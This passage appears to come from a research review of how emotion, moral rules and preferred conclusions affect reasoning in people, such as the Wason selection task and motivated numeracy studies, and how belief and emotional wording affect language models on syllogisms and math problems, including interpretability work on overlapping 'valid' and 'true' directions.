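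Part of the drop may come from rewrites that changed the original flaw, because readers who judged those rewrites correctly would be scored as wrong. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of rewrites from eight models and found that 89 percent preserved the flaw. They then kept the models and techniques that preserved it best, but some altered rewrites may have remained. The study also used only flawed arguments, so the results can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at telling good arguments from bad or more willing to accept any argument.

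Readers reported feeling no emotion about almost half of the arguments. Their F1 score was 0.44 when they felt no emotion, 0.34 when they felt sadness and 0.28 when they felt fear. It was 0.53 when they felt enjoyment, which was not significantly different from the score for no emotion. These figures don't establish that fear caused the mistakes, because someone who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to be alarmed by it.

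### What could explain these results?

Most of the researchers who found that emotion harms reasoning think it takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. Feelings and the memories they stir up would then leave less capacity for reasoning. Jung and colleagues call this the suppression theory. It fits the effects of induced mood, the phobic students' trouble reasoning about spiders, and the results with conditioned words, which may have reminded people of the unpleasant photographs. It also fits the finding that neutral mood-induction material does as much harm as negative material, since any distracting thought takes up capacity. The theory doesn't explain why Londoners reasoned better about terrorism, because they should have had the most distracting thoughts. It also gives little reason to expect the same effect in language models, unless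 emotional words in a prompt crowd out relevant ones in some comparable way.

A closely related explanation is that a frightening subject may draw attention away from the structure of an argument without filling working memory. Jung and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish the attention explanation from the working memory one, and both predict worse reasoning in nearly all the same cases.

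People may also understand emotional statements differently. If they took "if someone is abused, then she is depressed" to mean that only abused people are depressed, they would draw more invalid inferences even if they reasoned correctly from that reading. The Manchester follow-up tested this by having participants rate how far the first part of each statement guaranteed the second, and how far the second guaranteed the first. Their ratings predicted some of their errors but were about the same for emotional and neutral statements, so this kind of difference in interpretation probably isn't the main cause.

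Goel and Vartanian explain their result by suggesting that negative emotion makes people scrutinise their beliefs instead of relying on them. This accounts for the weaker belief bias about offensive subjects and among Londoners, and perhaps for the low error rate on negative content in Jung and colleagues' second experiment. It fits the veterans less well, because their advantage on combat problems was no greater when logic and belief conflicted than when the two agreed. It also conflicts with the finding that negatively conditioned words made reasoning worse.

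Some evidence from brain injuries suggests that emotion can help reasoning. In *Differential roles of polar orbital prefrontal cortex and parietal lobes*, Eimontaite, Goel and colleagues (2018) tested 92 Vietnam veterans with head wounds and 23 without. The premises of one argument were that there are either paedophiles or politicians in Texas, but not both, and that there are politicians in Texas. The conclusion, that there are no paedophiles there, follows logically but is hard to believe. Sixteen veterans with damage at the front of the frontal lobes did poorly on emotional arguments, mostly when logic and belief conflicted as they do here. Another 17, with damage to the parietal lobes further back, did poorly on neutral arguments. Eimontaite and colleagues conclude that emotion normally improves reasoning and that the frontal damage removes this benefit. But each veteran judged only four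 emotional arguments of this type, about half of which involved a conflict, so one mistake could change a person's score considerably.

The explanation that covers the most results separates a subject's personal relevance from the agitation it causes. An experiment tested this directly with 85 women, some of whom had experienced sexual abuse or a serious accident and others neither. All of them reasoned about both subjects while researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with agitation. Personal relevance improved their logic, and agitation independently impaired it. Relevance improved both their accuracy and their ability to discriminate (d′).

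On this view, Londoners and veterans reasoned well because the subject mattered to them, while conditioned words impaired reasoning because they carried feeling without relevance. Fear may outweigh relevance for people with a phobia. The same could be true of the veterans who had seen the heaviest fighting, although Blanchette and Campbell didn't measure agitation. The exam results are harder to explain, because exams matter to every student, yet students did worst on exam problems, even those who said exams didn't worry them. Agitation could have outweighed relevance there too, but a theory with two opposing influences can fit almost any result unless researchers measure both.

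## Do moral rules and preferred conclusions change how people reason?

Emotional subjects usually make people reason slightly worse, but a moral rule can make a hard logic problem easy. The clearest evidence comes from Wason's selection task, the card puzzle that students almost always got wrong after false feedback on an intelligence test. Researchers later used the same puzzle and tables of political data to test whether people also reason differently when they want a particular answer.

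### The selection task

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, B, 4 and 7. Which cards would you have to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side ..."?

- Turn over the A, because an odd number on the back would make the rule false.
- Leave the B. The rule covers only vowels, so any number on the back is fine.
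- Leave the 4. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant.
- Turn over the 7, because a vowel on the back would make the rule false.

Most people choose the A and many add the 4, but few choose the 7. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) reports that typically fewer than 10 percent of college students pick only the A and the 7.

In another version of the task, the cards stand for people at a party, with each person's drink on one side and age on the other. They show beer, diet coke, 23 and 19, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 21. Almost everyone sees that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 19-year-old's drink. These two cards correspond to the A and the 7. When Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people in 1982 to imagine themselves as police officers checking a bar for underage drinkers, 75 percent solved the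 problem, according to the magazine Nautilus. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* describes classroom demonstrations in which every student solved it.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule. Abstract rules are like the one about vowels. Everyday rules describe ordinary matters, such as how someone travels to a particular city. Deontic rules, like the one about beer, concern what people must or may do. For a rule of the form "if P then Q", people's choices were:

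| Cards chosen | Abstract rule | Everyday rule | Deontic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-Q (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |
| P and Q | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| P only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| P, Q and not-Q | 5% | 11% | 4% |

These percentages leave out people who chose any other combination of cards, so the true success rates are lower. Still, an everyday subject helps a little, and a rule about what people may do helps a great deal.

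### Why rules about permission are easier

Familiarity seems the obvious explanation, since most people have heard of underage drinking and can easily picture someone breaking the law. In an early British experiment that fits this idea, people pretended to be postal workers and checked whether sealed letters carried a fivepenny stamp. Of these people, 81 percent chose correctly, but only 15 percent solved the abstract version. The postal rule didn't help Americans, or younger British people who had never known a rule like it.

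But Cheng and Holyoak point out that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for better reasoning. People know plenty about food and drink, yet they did no better than usual with rules such as "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin." They did do better with a rule that a department store manager must initial large sales receipts, which few of them would have encountered.

Cheng and Holyoak suggest that people have a general understanding of permission, which they call a schema, and that they apply it to any rule that makes an action depend on a condition. The schema consists of four rules, which in the drinking example are:

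1. If someone drinks beer, they must be 21 or over.
2. If someone doesn't drink beer, they needn't be 21.
3. If someone is 21 or over, they may drink beer.
4. If someone is under 21, they must not drink beer.

Each rule determines what to do with one card. People should check the beer drinker because of the first rule and the 19-year-old because of the fourth. They can ignore the other two cards because of the second and third. In the abstract version, people have to work out for themselves that a card without an even number can't have a vowel (modus tollens). Anyone who understands permission already knows the equivalent step, which is the fourth rule.

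The schema differs from logic, although it gives the same answer here. If the law also required drinkers to have no recent conviction for drunk driving, the third rule would be wrong, because being old enough would no longer be sufficient. Other schemas can lead to errors. When people think about causes, they often treat an effect as proof of its usual cause, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

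In support of their theory, Cheng and Holyoak found that people did better on unfamiliar regulations when they could see them as permissions, and that explaining a regulation's purpose was an important cue. People also did better on a permission stated in abstract terms than on a concrete but arbitrary rule. *Pragmatic Reasoning with a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) cites a study in which children as young as nine solved the full task when it used a deontic rule.

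The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose an evolutionary explanation, described in Discover's *Cheating on the Brain*. They argue that small bands of early humans could hold together only if members followed social rules, such as returning gifts of food. Natural selection therefore favoured people who were good at spotting cheats, while nobody's survival depended on abstract logic. On this view, people solve the drinking problem easily because an underage drinker takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it.

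The two theories differ over rules that nobody profits from breaking. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the example that a nurse must wear gloves if someone spills blood, and cite evidence that people do better on such rules than on abstract ones. A nurse who forgets the gloves is careless, but isn't cheating anyone, so a general understanding of permission and obligation seems the better explanation for this case. (Abe and colleagues found that language models also do better on deontic rules.)

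A more basic objection is that the drinking problem and the vowel problem don't have the same logic. A vowel on the back of the 7 would make the vowel rule false, whereas a 19-year-old drinking beer would break the drinking rule without making it false. Ragni and colleagues describe the deontic version as a different task, in which people look for possible offenders instead of testing whether a claim is true. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection Task?*, make the same distinction between reasoning from a rule and reasoning about one. They add that Cheng and Holyoak's abstract permission problem contained extra details that the standard abstract problem lacks.

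The two problems therefore aren't matched, and some of the improvement must come from the change of task, though probably not all of it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) note in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that telling people to look for violations usually improves their performance only modestly.

### Wanting a rule to be false

Dawson and colleagues avoided this problem in two experiments. Every participant had to test whether a claim was true, and the researchers varied only whether the participant had a reason to dislike the claim.

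In the first, 44 students at Cornell University answered 24 questions about the strength of their emotions and learned whether they were high or low in "emotional lability". They then heard about a study of monks and rabbis. About half the students had to test the claim that everyone in the study with high lability had died early, and the rest had to test the same claim about low lability. They had to choose two of four cards, each of which represented one man and showed either high lability, low lability, early death or late death.

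Of the 24 students who tested a claim that threatened their own group, 11 chose correctly (46 percent). Of the other 20, 2 did (10 percent), which is worse than the one in six expected from picking two cards at random. Nearly all the students chose the card for the trait in question. The groups differed in how often they chose the card that people usually overlook, here the one for the man who died late.

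The second experiment used stereotypes that the students themselves supplied, such as that all women are bad drivers or that all Asian Americans are smart. The 80 students could now choose any number of cards. Their success rates were:

| | Own group | Another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotype | 52% | 16% |
| Positive stereotype | 14% | 20% |

An unpleasant claim helped students only when it was about their own group. Greater familiarity with stereotypes about their own group can't explain the result either, because it should have helped with positive stereotypes too. However, only 14 students tested a positive stereotype of their own group.

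Dawson and colleagues explain the results by the question people ask themselves about a claim. If the claim is welcome, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for evidence that supports it. If it is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for evidence against it, which is what the selection task requires. The students hadn't become better at logic in general, and Dawson and colleagues doubt that the advantage would carry over to an abstract version of the task.

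Disbelief could explain some of this. Earlier experiments found that people do better on the task when they suspect that the rule is false, and women may be surer than men that the stereotype about women's driving is false. Disbelief is a less likely explanation for the first experiment, because few students are likely to have had an opinion about emotional lability and lifespan. But most students expect to live a long time, so they might doubt a claim that people like them die young even if they had no wish to reject it.

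### How wishes could affect reasoning

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gives the standard account of how preferences affect thought. She distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. People who want to be accurate generally think harder and use better methods if they know any. If they don't, the extra effort can backfire. In one experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to uninformative details. Dawson and colleagues report that offering money for the right answer does little to improve performance on the selection task.

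People who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, according to Kunda. Their wish influences which memories and rules of inference they use. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, then conclude in good faith that the evidence is encouraging. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier work, because people don't notice that they would have found different evidence if they had wanted a different answer. Because they need a plausible case, people usually accept the evidence against their wish when it is strong enough.

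This account predicts that better reasoners should be better at constructing the case they need to believe what they want.

### Reading a table about gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this prediction on 1,111 American adults. (Dawson was one of the researchers.) Some participants read about a fictional study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers, to which the last column adds the percentages:

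| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298 (75%) |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128 (84%) |

Participants had to decide whether cities with the ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall than cities without it. Crime rose in a smaller percentage of the cities with the ban, but the raw counts suggest that the ban made things worse. The largest number in the table is the 223 cities with the ban where crime rose, which is about three times the 75 where it fell and about twice the 107 cities without the ban where it rose. The percentages are the fair comparison because the study included far more cities with the ban.

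Other participants saw the same table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Two more groups saw the same numbers presented as the results of a skin cream trial, with rashes that got better or worse. All participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers.

Overall, 59 percent got the answer wrong, which is worse than guessing. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped everyone, and about 75 percent of the top scorers in numeracy were right. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result favoured their side, while people with high numeracy were 45 points more likely. The 20-point difference between those gaps has a margin of error of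 16 points.

Kahan and colleagues think that highly numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted the tempting answer when it suited them and otherwise checked the percentages, which showed that the table supported their view. Dawson found the same pattern with the cards, but here it produces errors because people don't check a wrong answer they like. Kahan and colleagues add that this behaviour may even serve people's interests, since one voter's opinion on guns has no effect on crime, but holding an opinion that their friends reject could lose them those friends.

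This widely known finding has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 American adults, using the same numbers and assigning each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough for a fair test.

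People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, so preference, or something closely related to it, still mattered. But numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether the result was welcome or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the trend was the reverse of what that study found. The gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, although the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by others to repeat the original finding. One succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

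Results from Britain are similar. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, asked people to judge two fictional studies, one in which stricter regulations reduced carbon emissions and one in which they increased them. People's attitudes to regulation predicted how they read the data, and numeracy did not change the strength of this relationship. But more numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results.

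### Wishes or beliefs?

According to Kunda, critics of this line of research objected in the 1970s that people may reach convenient conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they want them to be true. For example, someone who supports gun control usually also believes that it works.

A calculation shows how this could happen without any wishful thinking. Imagine someone who is 90 percent sure that handgun bans reduce crime, assumes that a study will probably find the truth, and knows that they misread tables like this one 40 percent of the time. At first glance the table seems to show that the ban increased crime. The probability that it actually shows the opposite is

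(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

This person should distrust their first reading and give the answer they already believed. They'd be right when the table agreed with their belief and often wrong when it didn't, like someone engaged in wishful thinking. But a person with the same belief who misreads only 5 percent of tables should trust their reading, because the same formula gives a probability of 0.32.

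If this explanation is right, more numerate people should rely on their beliefs less. That fits Stagnaro and colleagues' figures for gun control but not their results across all five topics, where the political gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. They also measured people's beliefs about each policy's effects. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their beliefs, but accounting for this only reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer from 9.3 points to 8.1. Political identity therefore seems to have some influence of its own. This isn't certain, because political identity may partly reflect beliefs that the brief survey missed.

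Among 1,000 adults, Yu and Opfer found evidence that numeracy increased bias when they grouped people by prior attitude, but not when they grouped them by political identity. They measured attitude by asking whether gun control was likely to increase or decrease crime, which is a question about belief. Perhaps numerate people rely more on what they already think is true, although Stagnaro and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it. Yu and Opfer's participants also answered correctly only about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

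Much of the error may have little to do with politics. When Yu and Opfer showed the same data as shaded lines of equal length, which make the proportions visible, accuracy was 75 percent higher than with tables. The lines helped whether the result supported people's political views, contradicted them or was unrelated to them.

### Refusing to use a statistic

Sometimes people understand the evidence and decline to use it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines this for sacred values, which a community treats as too important to trade against anything else. One experiment suggests that people regard careful weighing of some questions as a moral failing. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving money and saving a child's life. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he finally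 chose the child. When he had to choose between two lives, they thought better of him for taking his time.

The same can apply to statistics. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses in a district that catch fire each year. Tetlock and colleagues call a base rate forbidden if using it would offend people's moral or political commitments, even if it is accurate.

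Researchers asked 330 people to imagine working for an insurance company in Columbus, Ohio. To make a fair profit, the company would have to charge $100 in the safest zone (where a house had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire damage), $200 in the middle zone (1 in 500) and $1,000 in the riskiest zone (1 in 100), or $430 if it charged everyone the same. Each participant set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest zone. Some then learned that 70 percent of that zone's residents were Black, compared with 10 percent in the safest zone, and could change their price.

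Of the participants whose earlier questionnaire answers marked them as liberal on race, 27 of 52 cut the price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. The liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and the other two groups together by $22. Liberals who had used the base rate before learning about its link with race were also more eager to attend a rally for racial equality. The instructions included a statement that some decision-makers feel they need to change their price at this point, which may have encouraged people to do so, but everyone who could revise the price for this reason read the same instructions.

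People can respond this way without misjudging risk. In a related experiment, Tetlock and colleagues had 199 students judge an insurance executive who faced a similar choice, and asked why they objected to pricing by risk. Liberals were more likely than others to say that the company shouldn't use the statistics even if they were true, and that charging different prices would be wrong even if it was profitable. They were no more likely to dispute the figures or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable. They kept their moral objection separate from the facts, so a researcher who scored only the final price would mistake that objection for a calculation error.

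Religious commitments, by contrast, affected people's judgements about what could have happened. Tetlock and colleagues asked 225 students about claims such as this one: if Joseph had left Mary and Jesus had grown up without a father, Jesus would have had a different personality. Christian fundamentalists resisted these claims far more than other students did, but had no special objection to the same reasoning about ordinary families. This looks like a content effect, since only the subject changed. However, the researchers' score combined ratings of how easily the first event could have happened and of whether the second would have followed from it. Someone who believes that God planned Jesus's life has a reason to deny that Joseph could have left, and makes no logical error in doing so.

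## Do language models confuse what is believable with what is valid?

Many do, especially when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning, but the best models of 2025 almost never made this mistake on simple syllogisms. Researchers have also found that, inside some smaller models, the activity involved in judging an argument valid overlaps with the activity involved in judging a statement true.

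### The first comparison with people

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether belief interferes with logical reasoning in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to nearly 1,000 people and five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of the larger one trained further to follow instructions (Flan-PaLM 2), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All five models date from 2022 or 2023 and are much less capable than current ones, although some early Gemini models gave similar results.

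The simplest of the three tasks was to complete a comparison, such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are …". The right answer is "bigger than seas", although this is false in reality. In the 2022 version, Chinchilla did no better than guessing unless the right answer was also true in reality. In the 2024 version, it received brief instructions and saw both possible answers, as the human participants did, and its accuracy was high whatever the content. The original result therefore depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Content still affected the models' confidence, which was lower when the right answer contradicted common knowledge.

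Another task was to judge syllogisms. The researchers wrote 12 sets of four arguments, using the same three terms throughout each set, in every combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. People and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. The researchers' statistical results imply these accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
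|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2 (medium) | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

These gaps are 0.31, 0.58 and 0.42 on the content-effect score, compared with 0.65 for the students that Evans and colleagues tested in 1983. Both people and models tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Logic affected the answers of people and three of the five models more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the students. Larger models were more accurate overall but not always less biased.

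Chinchilla showed less bias when it had to pick the valid conclusion from a list instead of judging one argument at a time. This fits the idea that belief mainly changes how readily a model says "valid", since choosing from a list doesn't require a threshold for saying it. But in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024), models from the Pythia and LLaMA families chose from nine options for each pair of premises, and most were still less accurate when the right conclusion was false in the real world.

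Those models also made mistakes unrelated to the subject. They rarely chose "nothing follows", even when it was correct. One LLaMA model's answers suggested that it was copying the pattern of words such as "all" and "some" from the premises into the conclusion, without using either logic or belief.

### Newer models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 arguments and made three more versions of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order and one with both changes. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed, but they varied widely. The last column of this table, which is explained below, estimates how large the gap would be if belief had no influence:

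| Model | Agree | Conflict | Gap | Gap expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +47 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +32 | +23 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +8 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −14 | −25 |

The gaps partly reflect how Poddar and colleagues sorted the arguments. They counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 arguments on which belief and logic "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A model that called every argument invalid without reading it would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, and would seem to have a 52-point belief bias.

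Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16 percent of valid arguments. The last column of the table shows the gap that each model's overall acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments would produce if believability made no difference. Across all 14 models, these rates account for about 7 of the 10.8 points. They also explain Gemma's negative gap, which comes from accepting too many arguments of every kind rather than from a preference for unbelievable conclusions.

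A better measure of the effect of content is how often a model's answer changes when nonsense words replace the real ones. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 24 percent of arguments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on fewer than 1 percent.

Poddar and colleagues also conclude that models judge logical form better than plausibility, with average scores of 82 and 56 percent. But they asked the models only whether the conclusion followed. To get the second score, they regraded the same answers, counting "correct" as a judgement that the conclusion was believable. A model with perfect logic would score only 51 percent, because validity and believability coincide in 82 of the 160 arguments. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the models were bad at recognising plausible claims.

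Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided the sorting problem in their 2025 study by using a content-effect score that would be 0 for a model that called every syllogism invalid. They tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 1,280 syllogisms about ordinary categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 when the models answered immediately, and from about 0 to 0.15 when they wrote a chain of thought first.

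These results also help to show whether belief affects a model's ability to recognise valid arguments or only its readiness to accept them. Answering immediately, Qwen3-14B accepted these shares:

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 97% | 9% |
| Implausible | 61% | 3% |

The model's threshold for saying "valid" (c) was −0.3 for plausible conclusions and 0.8 for implausible ones, so it accepted the plausible ones much more readily. It was also better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was plausible (d′ of 3.3, compared with 2.2 for implausible conclusions). This measure can be calculated for six of the ten models, and all six had a lower d′ when the conclusion was implausible. The other four accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, which makes z infinite. In people, the pooled experiments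 found no average difference in this ability between plausible and implausible conclusions.

The models may have struggled with the premises instead of the conclusions. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. One argument in the test begins "All canines are cats", which a model could misread or silently correct before it reaches the conclusion.

### Rules about what people must do

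Lampinen and colleagues also used the selection task, in which people do much better with rules about permission and duty than with abstract ones. One realistic rule was that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute, and one arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. The task required choosing exactly two of four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

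People did no better than guessing overall. Only the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance. They were correct about 38 percent of the time on the realistic rules and 16 percent on the arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people. They also did better on the realistic rules than on the arbitrary ones, although the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

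The word "must" can't explain the advantage, because the arbitrary rules contained it as well. Results on two other sets of rules suggest that expectations matter. Models did well above chance on senseless combinations, such as a rule that passengers travelling abroad must have a medical degree. But they did little better than guessing when a rule contradicted expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit. The skydiving rule still imposes a duty, so a general understanding of duties isn't enough to make a problem easy for these models.

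Abe and colleagues compared duties with descriptions more systematically in 2026. They gave nine models 80 rules that required or forbade something, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", and 80 that described cards, such as "If a number is prime, then the opposite side has a lowercase letter." They left out permissions because nobody can break a rule that only allows something, so there would be no card to turn over. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the two right cards.

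Every model did better on the duties, whatever the style of prompt, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. With no worked examples, the results for four of them were:

| Model | Duties and prohibitions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Asking for a chain of thought didn't always narrow the gap. It raised Llama's accuracy on duties to 83.8 percent but lowered its accuracy on descriptions to 45 percent.

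The models typically erred by choosing cards that repeated words from the rule and overlooking "not", an error psychologists call matching bias. One rule was that if the car is not in front of the building, the lawyer needs to file a document with the court. The cards to check are "Car in the parking lot" and "Document not filed", but two models chose "Car in front of the building". Matching can also lead to the right answer. If a visitor must not enter, the card that could reveal a violation shows the visitor entering, which repeats the rule's words. On duties and prohibitions, Llama always chose the card that could reveal a violation when that card repeated the rule's words, but only 47.5 percent of the time when it didn't.

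For the strongest models, some of the gap between duties and descriptions may come from ambiguous problems. The prompt didn't specify what kinds of things were on the two sides of a card. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. One card showed "Fast", which isn't a musical note, so a word such as "sad" on the back would break the rule. It therefore makes sense to turn the card over, but both gpt-oss models were marked wrong for doing so. On descriptive rules with two negations, gpt-oss-120b chose the corresponding card 45 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 55 percent, whereas neither ever chose it on the equivalent duties.

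Models seem to reason better about duties, as people do, but neither study shows that morality helps. A visitor who fails to enter a room with the lamp on wrongs nobody. A test of moral charge would compare duties like that one with duties where a breach would hurt someone.

### Where "valid" and "plausible" overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the confusion in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found a direction for validity in three steps:

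1. They asked a model to judge many syllogisms and recorded its activity at each layer just before it answered.
2. They averaged the activity for the arguments that the model called valid, and separately for those it called invalid.
3. They subtracted one average from the other.

In symbols, v(validity) = μ(valid) − μ(invalid), where μ is an average. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false, such as "All evergreens are pines": v(plausibility) = μ(true) − μ(false). They sorted the examples by the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct, to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

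To test whether a direction affected the model's answers, the researchers added it to the model's activity when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed almost every answer when done in the later layers, but almost none when done in the early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

They then measured how similar the two directions were by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the two models they studied most closely, the average cosine was between 0.48 and 0.64. Moving a model's activity towards "true" therefore also moves it some way towards "valid".

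The most direct evidence of confusion came from swapping the directions. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the swap reversed more than three quarters of the answers. The validity direction could likewise change a model's judgement of whether a statement was true.

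The overlap also helped predict how biased a model was. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content-effect score (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10).

But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the bias was much smaller when the models wrote a chain of thought, while the overlap stayed about the same. Writing a chain of thought may make the verdict more decisive. In Qwen2.5-32B, it left fewer arguments near the boundary between valid and invalid, so a small influence from plausibility would change fewer answers.

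Some of the similarity could also come from how the model chooses an approving word rather than from how it judges the argument. In everyday English, "valid" and "true" are near-synonyms, and the researchers recorded the activity just before the model produced one of them.

### Harmful requests and upsetting subjects

Bertolazzi and colleagues made a comparison more relevant to charged content. They asked the models whether each of 916 requests, half of them harmful, was harmful or harmless, and found the direction that separated the two answers. They did this to check that the directions for validity and plausibility weren't similar merely because both came from questions with two possible answers. Another comparison used questions about which of two categories was broader.

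The harmlessness direction was nearly unrelated to validity. In the two models studied most closely, its average cosine similarity with the validity direction was within 0.17 of zero for both comparisons. This is some evidence against one way a dangerous subject could distort a model's logic. If "harmful" overlapped with "invalid" as strongly as "true" overlaps with "valid", a model might reject sound arguments about poisons because of their subject.

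However, the models here judged requests for information, and none of the syllogisms had a harmful subject. A model might respond differently to an argument that mentions a poison than to a request for one. A dangerous subject could also cause errors without making the model more likely to answer "invalid", for example if the model misread a premise or skipped a step.

The other experiments on belief provide little evidence about charged subjects, because their false conclusions are mostly odd rather than upsetting. Of the 12 sets of syllogisms that Lampinen and colleagues wrote, one is about guns and one is about dishonest politicians, but the rest are about subjects such as vegetables, whales and diamonds. With only one set on each charged subject, the results can't separate the effect of the subject from the peculiarities of those arguments.

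How well belief bias predicts the effect of charged subjects depends on what causes the bias. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the faulty arguments people write, including any they write when upset, or may favour believable conclusions because most of the text they learn to predict is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn to associate validity with truth because their training data contains few valid arguments with false premises. If either of the last two explanations is right, models should reason no worse about a true statement about a massacre than about a true statement about whales.

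## Does emotional wording make models worse at the same problem?

Emotional wording usually makes models slightly worse at the same problem. When researchers rewrote whole problems in an emotional voice, smaller models lost about five percentage points of accuracy and more capable ones about two. Part of that loss probably comes from the rewriting rather than the emotion. Most models lose even less when researchers only add an emotional sentence before the original problem.

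### Building the pairs

Dokme and colleagues, who wrote the grade problem with the angry student, built their test from 900 problems. Of these, 400 came from GSM8K, 300 from MultiArith, which has easier arithmetic, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. They rewrote each problem six times, once each to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and then rewrote each emotional version in a neutral tone. This gave them 5,400 pairs.

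Five variants of a small language model, trained for the task, rewrote the problems. For each problem and emotion, Dokme and colleagues discarded the versions that failed their checks on the mathematics and, of the rest, kept the one least similar to the original by an automatic measure. The variant that wrote it then removed the emotional wording without seeing the original.

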